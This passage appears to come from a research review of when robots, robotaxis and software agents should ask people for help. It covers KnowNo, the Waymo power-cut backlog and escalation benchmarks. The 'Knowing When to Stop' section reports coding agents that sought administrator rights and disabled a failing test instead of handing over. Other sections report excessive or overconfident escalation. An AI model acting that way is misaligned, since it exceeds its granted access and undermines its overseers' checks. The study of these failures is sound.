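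Sensing takes little effort here because the data already exist, but in other cases it can take more effort than asking a person. *ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated household robot that has to find one particular object among several similar ones. Driving to an object for a closer look carries a penalty of 1 per unit of distance. The first question to the user carries a penalty of 0.5 and each further one 0.1 more, and the simulated user gives fewer useful answers as the questions accumulate. Checking the robot's memory of earlier observations carries a penalty of 0.01.

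After training on these costs, the robot succeeded in 61.5% of tasks, about as often as the strongest untrained model at 60.0%, and the average cost of a successful run fell from 3.3 to 1.6. The robot had learned to check its memory and ask before driving anywhere. Without the ability to ask, it succeeded in only 10.5% of tasks. Without memory, it succeeded in 52%, at a cost of 2.3.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives the best rule for a software agent that can search for missing information or request it from a busy person. Under this rule, the agent asks after a set number of failed searches and may keep searching while it waits for the person to be free.

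### Where the price of a question comes from

All these rules depend on the penalty for asking, which researchers have set in very different ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, analysed written directions for navigation to estimate how much each kind of answer reduces uncertainty, then set higher penalties for the more informative kinds. The penalty is 0.240 for a hint about the route, 0.182 for a description of the object, 0.162 for the name of the room, and 0.103 for confirmation that the robot has found the right object. A successful run scores e to the power of minus the total penalty, so a single route hint reduces the score from 1 to 0.79.

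One benchmark tested several navigation agents on 500 simulated searches. When the rules showed each agent the price of each type of question and a limited budget, an agent called GTA asked 3.4 questions per search instead of 8.3. Its success rate barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.0%, so most of its questions had evidently been unnecessary. Two other agents also kept roughly the same success rate, but that of a fourth, COIN, fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. The prices reflect how much of the navigation the robot leaves to someone else, which suits a benchmark of autonomy, but they don't measure the burden on a person. A yes-or-no confirmation has the lowest price, yet it may require someone to stop work and look at a screen.

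The burden of a question also depends on when the robot asks it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty for asking that is highest just after the last question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds that penalty. Unlike the carrot-sorting rule, this rule can lead the robot to ask which of two goals the person has even when both call for the same next action.

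*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the burden of questions from a robot that picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves. In an online study, 14 people with limited mobility, 3 occupational therapists imitating such limitations and 89 other people answered a robot's questions, in most conditions while doing another task, and rated the workload. The researchers used these ratings to build a model that predicts the workload of the next question from recent questions. The robot compares a pessimistic estimate for its preferred way of picking up the food with an optimistic estimate for its second choice. It asks for help when the optimistic estimate is higher by more than the predicted workload multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

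In a test with 19 people eating banana, carrot and melon, the robot's success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and workload changed 47% less than with a robot that always asked. In simulation, a small difference in workload ratings had a large effect. People with limited mobility and the therapists had rated the workload at 0.40 on average, against 0.36 for the others. With a workload model based on their ratings, the robot asked less, and its average success was 0.34 instead of 0.67, close to the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. A designer who weighed questions this way could leave the people who most need the robot with one that seldom asks and often drops their food.

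### KnowNo and the promise of coverage

KnowNo avoids the need for a price. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed it for robots that use a language model to plan from spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
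2. The model assigns a probability to each option, as in a multiple-choice test.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model scores the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks a person. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.05, the robot would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

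The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which failure detectors use to limit false alarms. KnowNo uses it to limit how often the set omits the correct step, so it calibrates on 400 scenarios in which a person has labelled that step. If the designer sets a target of 85% success, the set includes the correct step at least 85% of the time, and the person can pick it out. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability that any correct step received during the task, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

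Ren and colleagues tested their method on real robots with the language model PaLM 2-L. The comparison method adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. The researchers tuned that total so both methods planned equally well.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a help request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
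| Sorting toy food, comparison | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, comparison | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets and asked fewer questions than the comparison method, though it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks despite the 85% target, because the guarantee covers choosing an action, not carrying it out. The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, the text describes every relevant object and the person answers correctly. It does not require a good language model. With GPT-3.5, planning in the kitchen scenarios was still 87% correct, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

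Coverage lets a designer promise a success rate without trusting the model's probabilities or deciding what a person's time is worth. Pathak and Krishna's rule minimises cost instead, and does not guarantee a success rate. If the cost of asking is set at 8 or more, the robot never asks, even if its diagnosis is wrong two times out of three.

KnowNo doesn't factor in the harm done by a mistake or by interrupting someone with a question. In the kitchen tasks, asking for help raised the success rate by 25 percentage points over never asking. The robot asked in 67% of tasks, so each question added about 0.37 successes. If a failure did 10 units of harm, each question would prevent about 3.7 units. Asking would therefore be worthwhile if an interruption did 3 units of harm but not if it did 6, yet a robot using KnowNo would ask just as often in either case. The designer could lower the target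 success rate when people are busy, but the method provides no way to calculate by how much.

### What followed KnowNo

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found KnowNo too conservative: it had a high success rate but asked very many unnecessary questions. Having the language model list the plausible actions directly gave more accurate sets, but without the guarantee.

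*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changed the language model itself, penalising it during training whenever a wrong action stayed in the set beside the correct one. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, a small model trained this way asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. Both versions completed 98.7% of missions, so they were still asking more than the target required. Requests fell from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps at a target of 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%. The method therefore helped least at high targets, where conformal planners ask most often.

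Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the robot still asks the necessary ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail, such as "a mug" and "a ceramic mug" when the kitchen also contains a glass one. A good robot should ask which mug the person prefers, but not which appliance to use for toasting bread. KnowNo and two other conformal methods usually asked either every time or never, whatever the type of instruction. Prompting the model to label its answer certain or uncertain often worked better. The language models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when a question is needed. But coverage alone cannot show whether a robot's questions are sensible, because a robot that always asked a well-informed person would also meet KnowNo's guarantee.

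The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that separates ambiguity in an instruction from the difficulty of the task. This distinction matters when a robot is deciding whether to ask a person for help, because the person knows which mug they want but may not know why a grasp keeps failing.

The method of Lidard and colleagues comes closest to combining a reliability guarantee with a limit on interruptions. A user sets maximum rates for both failures and help requests, and the calibration searches for settings that satisfy both with high probability. If it finds none, the designer learns before deployment that the robot needs either better predictions or more of people's time.

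## What help requests do to the people who answer them

Supervisors have other work to do, and their answers may come late or be wrong. Rules for deciding when a robot should ask for help usually simplify this by treating the penalty for asking and the supervisor's error rate as known. A robot's messages also change how people behave, even when the robot isn't asking for anything.

### Do people act on a robot's stated confidence?

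Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, an online experiment with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a mostly dark map to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving by hand and letting the robot drive itself. Hitting a crater ended the task, while debris threw the robot off course only when it was driving itself. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for every step they drove by hand.

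Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, an early form of GOA generated the report from simulated runs, while for another the software picked it at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

Participants failed less often with simulation-based reports than with none, but they also gave up more often, perhaps because they learned from the report that a task was hard. They drove more by hand when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence. The effect on failures was probably modest. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, and the test treats 904 tasks as independent although each person did about eight.

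More worryingly, people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so a robot with badly calibrated confidence could mislead its supervisor. The researchers did not test whether random reports changed the failure rate, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much came from people being more careful after any warning.

Trust ratings rose only slightly with simulation-based reports, and the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Ratings depended far more on how well the robot drove. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a second paper from the same group, does list increased trust among its results, along with better performance and better choices of who should drive. The evidence that reports change behaviour is therefore firmer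 than the evidence that they change trust.

All the reports in the first experiment came before the task, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a report that changes halfway through. In the later ET-GOA demonstration, the only supervisor was one of the researchers.

### Learning from what past help achieved

When a robot requests help instead of only sending a report, it asks the supervisor to stop what they are doing. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to send alerts only when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. The person helps by placing a waypoint on the map, and the robot drives there before it resumes exploring.

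The decision works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the robot's recent history, including its speed, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and maps of nearby obstacles.
2. One output predicts how much progress the robot will make alone.
3. A second output predicts how much progress will follow if a person steps in.
4. A third output scores the two options, alerting and carrying on, and the robot takes the one with the higher score.

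The first two outputs only help the network learn useful features during training. The third output makes the decision. The network learned to produce it through reinforcement learning on 134 recorded simulator runs, with simulated interventions modelled partly on 27 real operators.

During training, each step earned 1 point if the explored area grew and lost 1 if it didn't. An alert that led to help and then to progress earned

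1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ)

where Δ is the newly explored area. This gives about 6 points for the slightest progress, 10.5 for 3 m² and never more than 11, so an intervention that opens up a whole new tunnel earns hardly more than one that frees the robot from a corner. An alert followed by help but no progress lost 1 point. If nobody responded, the alert lost 1 point when the robot got going by itself and earned 1 when it stayed stuck.

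Unlike the act-or-ask threshold, this scheme has no separate term for the operator's time. It also credits the operator with any progress after an intervention, even if the robot would have freed itself. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the interventions made a difference by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without help. On average, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

They then tested the policy outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions while also checking labels on objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or if the explored area did not grow for 10 seconds. In the third, the learned policy triggered the alerts. The order of the sessions was random.

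| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to help and progress | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time after an alert | not applicable | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
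| Usefulness of alerts | not applicable | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The robot explored significantly more with learned alerts than in either of the other sessions, and participants reported significantly less workload. The number of alerts and the share that succeeded also differed significantly between sessions, but recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness did not.

Multiplying the averages gives about 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session with fixed thresholds, compared with about 7 and 4 with the learned policy. The learned policy cut unsuccessful alerts by more than half and lost only about one successful alert per session.

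Workload was highest in the session without alerts. Participants said that alerts spared them from constantly checking on the robot, especially when the labelling task was demanding. A request for help therefore doesn't always add to a supervisor's burden, because the supervisor of a robot that never asks has to keep checking whether it is stuck.

In the field, Jiang and colleagues compared their learned policy for sending alerts only with fixed thresholds, but in simulation they also tested stronger alternatives. One was a simple rule that sent an alert when the robot's predicted progress was low alone and high with help. With both simulated experts and simulated novices, this rule achieved nearly 60% of the learned policy's gain in explored area over fixed thresholds. A designer might get much of the benefit by predicting both quantities well, without using reinforcement learning.

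### Alert fatigue

People who receive many pointless alerts tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alert fatigue. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to send fewer requests, but also warn that a supervisor who hears too little from the robot can lose track of what it is doing.

Ten-minute sessions are too short to show alert fatigue. At the rates in the Spot study, an eight-hour shift would bring more than 400 unsuccessful alerts with fixed thresholds and about 190 with the learned policy. A supervisor might learn to ignore alerts in either case. The share of alerts that succeed would then fall over the shift, and a policy trained on fresh operators' responses would overestimate how much help it would get. In the simulations, people always responded at once, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

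The learned policy still called for help about every 56 seconds. One person could handle that rate from one robot while doing a second task, but not from ten robots, so companies with large fleets need robots that ask far less often.

### Why staffing for the average fails

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the best-documented fleet of this kind. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain, and the software can use or reject their advice.

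Such an arrangement can work on ordinary days and fail on a bad one. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question every two hours, and each answer takes one minute. The cars then ask about 6.7 questions a minute (800/120), which keeps about 7 people busy. Questions arrive unevenly, so the company needs some spare staff. With 15 people, fewer than 1 question in 200 has to wait, provided the cars ask independently of one another.

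If something happened across the whole city and each car asked for help every ten minutes, the company would get 80 questions a minute. Answering them would keep 80 people busy, but the company has 15.

Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue eventually stops growing, but only after most of the fleet has stopped. Fifteen people answer 15 questions a minute. If a car drives for ten minutes between an answer and its next question, only about 150 cars can be moving at once. The other 650 wait about 43 minutes each. Roughly 400 cars would have stopped within ten minutes of the change. Doubling the staff to 30 would still leave 500 cars standing.

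The calculation for ordinary days assumes that cars need help independently of one another. One car's confusing roadworks are unrelated to another car's double-parked van, so busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across a fleet. The calculation fails in a power cut, flood or earthquake, when every car has the same problem and asks for help at the same time.

This problem gets worse as a fleet grows. A fleet of 8,000 cars asking for help independently would need about 90 people for the same standard of service, not 150, because random variation matters less in larger numbers. A company that staffs efficiently therefore has less spare capacity per car as it grows. If all 8,000 cars began asking for help every ten minutes, those 90 people could keep only 11% of them moving, compared with 19% in the smaller fleet.

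### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars wait until an agent answers.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. According to Waymo, they crossed dark traffic signals without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

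Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests and the resulting backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some had other causes, such as the heavy traffic, and Waymo points out that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Few cars therefore needed someone to fetch them, but the percentage doesn't measure how long the others blocked the road, since a car that moved off after forty minutes counts the same as one that moved off after three.

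*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents from city records involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters who reached the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, had to move another Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Other Waymo cars blocked a second fire crew and several public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency cautions that city records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported.

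Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars already on the streets stayed there until they got moving again or someone collected them.

People trying to get the cars moved formed a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. A company that plans its staffing only around help requests from its cars will fail to account for these calls.

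### Fewer questions, or a better queue

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs to cross dark signals with fewer checks. When hundreds of cars need the same information, sending it to all of them at once helps more than adding dozens of agents. In the invented example, cutting the questions to one per car per hour would leave enough work for about 13 people, which the original 15 could just handle.

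Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. This applies event-triggered assessment to a whole fleet. A surge of similar requests shows that conditions have changed for all the cars, rather than that one car is unsure, and counting requests takes almost no computation. But the alert as the company describes it covers only dead signals. After an earthquake, cars would send different requests, about rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road.

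Critics focused on how the company managed the event. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor methods for ranking and assigning requests made the delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would have, though this is speculation based on what he has seen elsewhere in the industry.

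Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering questions in the order they arrive can then waste an answer, because the first car gets permission to go but can't move until an agent has dealt with the car in front. A car in front of an ambulance should also come before one on an empty side street. An act-or-ask threshold based on a fixed burden per question doesn't account for these effects. In a backlog, each question also delays every car behind it in the queue, so a fleet should set a stricter threshold for asking as the queue grows.

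At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising operational problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote agents it has per car, or when it would have more capacity. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that staff had to collect at least 63 cars by hand.

### When stopping to wait is unsafe

Whether a robot in doubt can safely stop depends on whether anyone else needs the space it occupies, though engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. The robot arm that paused before reaching its limits was in nobody's way. A car that stops at an intersection lowers its own risk of a crash but creates risks for other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

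Engineers call the state that a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's scale, where a person must be ready to take over. Waymo classes its system as level 4, where the system is supposed to handle its own failures.

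A designer can avoid an open-ended wait by giving every request a time limit and a fallback. The trucking company Aurora describes such a rule in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A driverless truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the company's description of its own design, not a test result, and a truck on a freeway with a hard shoulder can pull over more easily than a car in a gridlocked city. A car could still improve its chances by asking for help before it enters the intersection, while there is somewhere to pull over.

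The fallback also has to work when the machine cannot contact anyone. Smith points out that if the power cut had brought down every wireless network, the cars could not have received remote help, however many agents were on duty.

### When the answer is wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives US transport safety investigators' preliminary findings on an incident three weeks after the power cut. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent promptly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

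In this case, asking made the outcome worse. If nobody had answered, the car would have stayed where it was, as the law required. A designer could guard against this by asking for a second opinion when a wrong "No" would be much more harmful than a wrong "Yes". That would double the work for those questions, which the people answering could handle on an ordinary day but not during a backlog.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven self-driving companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. There is also a more general reason to doubt it. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall, but it asks for help when its own evidence doesn't settle a question, so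 it has little to check the answer against.

The report also raises concerns about transmission delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. These delays matter when a person steers the car remotely, but when a stopped car needs advice, they are trivial compared with the minutes or longer it may wait for a free agent.

Remote help has worked as intended in other cases. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB investigators, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent could do things the car could not, and had only one car to deal with.

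### What regulators still cannot check

None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help. Without that rate and the number of agents, outsiders cannot repeat the staffing calculation with real figures or judge whether a company could handle another surge. According to the report, no federal standards govern remote assistance.

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with city agencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The invented example supports linking the rules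 to fleet size, since a large fleet with efficient staffing stalls more completely than a small one. It also suggests that regulators should ask how a company would reduce the number of questions in an emergency, because no realistic number of backup agents could answer them all.

The question has become more pressing as Waymo's fleet has grown. It had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts it at 4,488 in November. Waymo recalled every car because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. California had already banned the company's cars from its freeways that month, after incidents that included one car trying to pass a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

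The hand-signal fault matters for the next power cut because police officers direct traffic at dark intersections, as they did in San Francisco. Waymo has made its cars more decisive at these intersections so that they send fewer help requests. Some of the earlier requests were unnecessary, but others may have given a remote agent the chance to notice an officer in the road.

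## Software agents deciding when to turn to a human

A language-model agent works towards a goal by running commands, editing files or calling other software, reading each result before choosing the next step. Companies use these agents to write code, query databases and handle routine decisions. Like a robotaxi at a dark traffic signal, an agent can stop and pass a question to a person, which researchers call escalation.

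Each part of event-triggered self-assessment has a counterpart in a coding agent, though some of the counterparts are much vaguer:

| Part | Robot running ET-GOA | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Simulated positions for every time step | What the agent expects a command to do, which it seldom writes down |
| Trigger | MQA falls below a threshold | An error message, a failed test or a missing input |
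| Reassessment | New simulations of the rest of the task | The model reasons about whether it can still finish |
| Help request | A report of low confidence, on which the supervisor may act | A question to the user, or a report that hands the task over |

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how these parts work together when something breaks. The researchers took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced one of twelve problems into each agent's working environment. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder that only an administrator could change. Six of the problems required outside help, while others cleared on a second try or only prevented testing. For each lasting problem, the researchers defined what evidence the agent would need. For the locked folder, that was a refused edit plus a check of who owned the files. Eight models made 19,371 runs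 of up to 80 steps each.

When a problem required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, yet in about a third of runs they continued until they ran out of steps. In the locked-folder example, the agent had enough evidence by step 5, but it went on to seek administrator rights and switch off the failing test. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it should have changed its plan.

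Adding a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs. The tool also led to a few premature handoffs on tasks where the problem would have cleared. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly ever used the tool. For that model, the researchers added an external, rule-based monitor that prompted a review of the remaining work when a known pattern of evidence appeared. With the monitor, the model completed 21.8% of a separate set of tasks once the environment was working again, up from 7.6%.

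This monitor is the closest software equivalent of ET-GOA, because a check that takes little computation, outside the model, triggers a more thorough assessment. It also depends on rules written in advance, much like a robot's list of assumptions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from examples instead. Some of these examples come from real sessions in which a coding agent asked its user a question. The developers removed the question and the answer, and the monitor had to recognise from the earlier steps that the agent needed a person. Such examples can't include questions that agents should have asked but didn't.

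An agent can ask for help at the right time and still hand over too little information. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' reports almost always named the problem and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and tested. Whoever took over would have had to work out the rest.

### When escalation is cheaper than acting

A locked folder leaves the agent no useful alternative to asking for help. More often, an agent has an answer that may be wrong, and it faces the same choice between acting and asking as Pathak and Krishna's robot. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the person's answer as always correct, which gives a simpler rule. If *p* is the chance that the agent is right, *c*ₗ the cost of escalating and *c*𝓌 the cost of an error, the agent should escalate when

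*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝓌

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should turn to a human when its confidence is below 75%. That threshold rises to 90% if an error is ten times as bad, and to 98% if it is fifty times as bad.

Overconfidence makes an agent act at a lower chance of success than it should. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points will act when its true chance is as low as 65%. At that point, the expected harm from acting is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the harm from asking.

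To see what thresholds language models use, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them cases from four large records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Because the hint showed how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

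The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error, in escalations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

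A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint indicated certainty. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so most of these thresholds would suit some job. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with Llama 4 Maverick would change its escalation policy drastically, perhaps without noticing. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. Several models also escalated more at some high accuracies than at lower ones, so a single threshold only roughly summarises their behaviour.

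The researchers then removed the hint and measured each model's escalation rate again. They treated the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%) were overconfident. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was only two points too high because its errors partly cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

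This method assumes the hint affects escalation only through the model's confidence. But a model that escalates less because nothing in the prompt draws attention to errors will also look overconfident. The 66% is therefore better evidence that models escalate too rarely without a hint than that they hold a particular belief about their accuracy.

### What prompting and training changed

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often the models made the lower-cost choice.

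| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| With the cost of errors | 64% | 76% |
| With longer reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

The smaller Qwen model improved only when it was given both the costs and more time to reason about them. Longer reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, which cancelled the benefit.

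The researchers also trained this model on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. Afterwards it made the right choice in 98–100% of cases, even for films, which the training had left out. Without the hint, however, the model still needed an accuracy for the calculation, so it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly in only 48–68% of cases when errors cost four times as much as escalations.

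Getting a reliable confidence estimate is difficult over a long task. In tests with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all stages of the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late. A designer can't simply combine the agent's confidence in each step either, because the result depends on how often errors occur together. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the share of runs without errors can range from 50%, when no run contains more than one error, to 95%, when the errors always occur together.

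Average accuracy is also a poor guide to which tasks to escalate. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use that number to pick out the tasks it will fail. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that recent models are noticeably better calibrated but have not consistently improved at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from the rest.

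### When the instructions leave something out

These estimates all concern answers the agent knows might be wrong. But an agent can also fill a gap in its instructions with a guess, without treating the guess as a decision. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, usually written HiL-Bench, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*

The 300 tasks began as coding tasks and database questions that leading models could usually solve. People then introduced three to five information gaps into each task, 1,131 in total, by removing a necessary detail, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One database question, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Each gap had a single correct answer, which the agent could not look up or reasonably guess. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a separate language model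 that supplied the answer if a question targeted one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 11% of them when it had only the description of a database task, and about 63% when it could also explore the database and run queries. A single round of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

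The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. Recall is the share of gaps the model asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap.

| Model and kind of task | Solved with full information | Solved with the option to ask | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
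| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, coding | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

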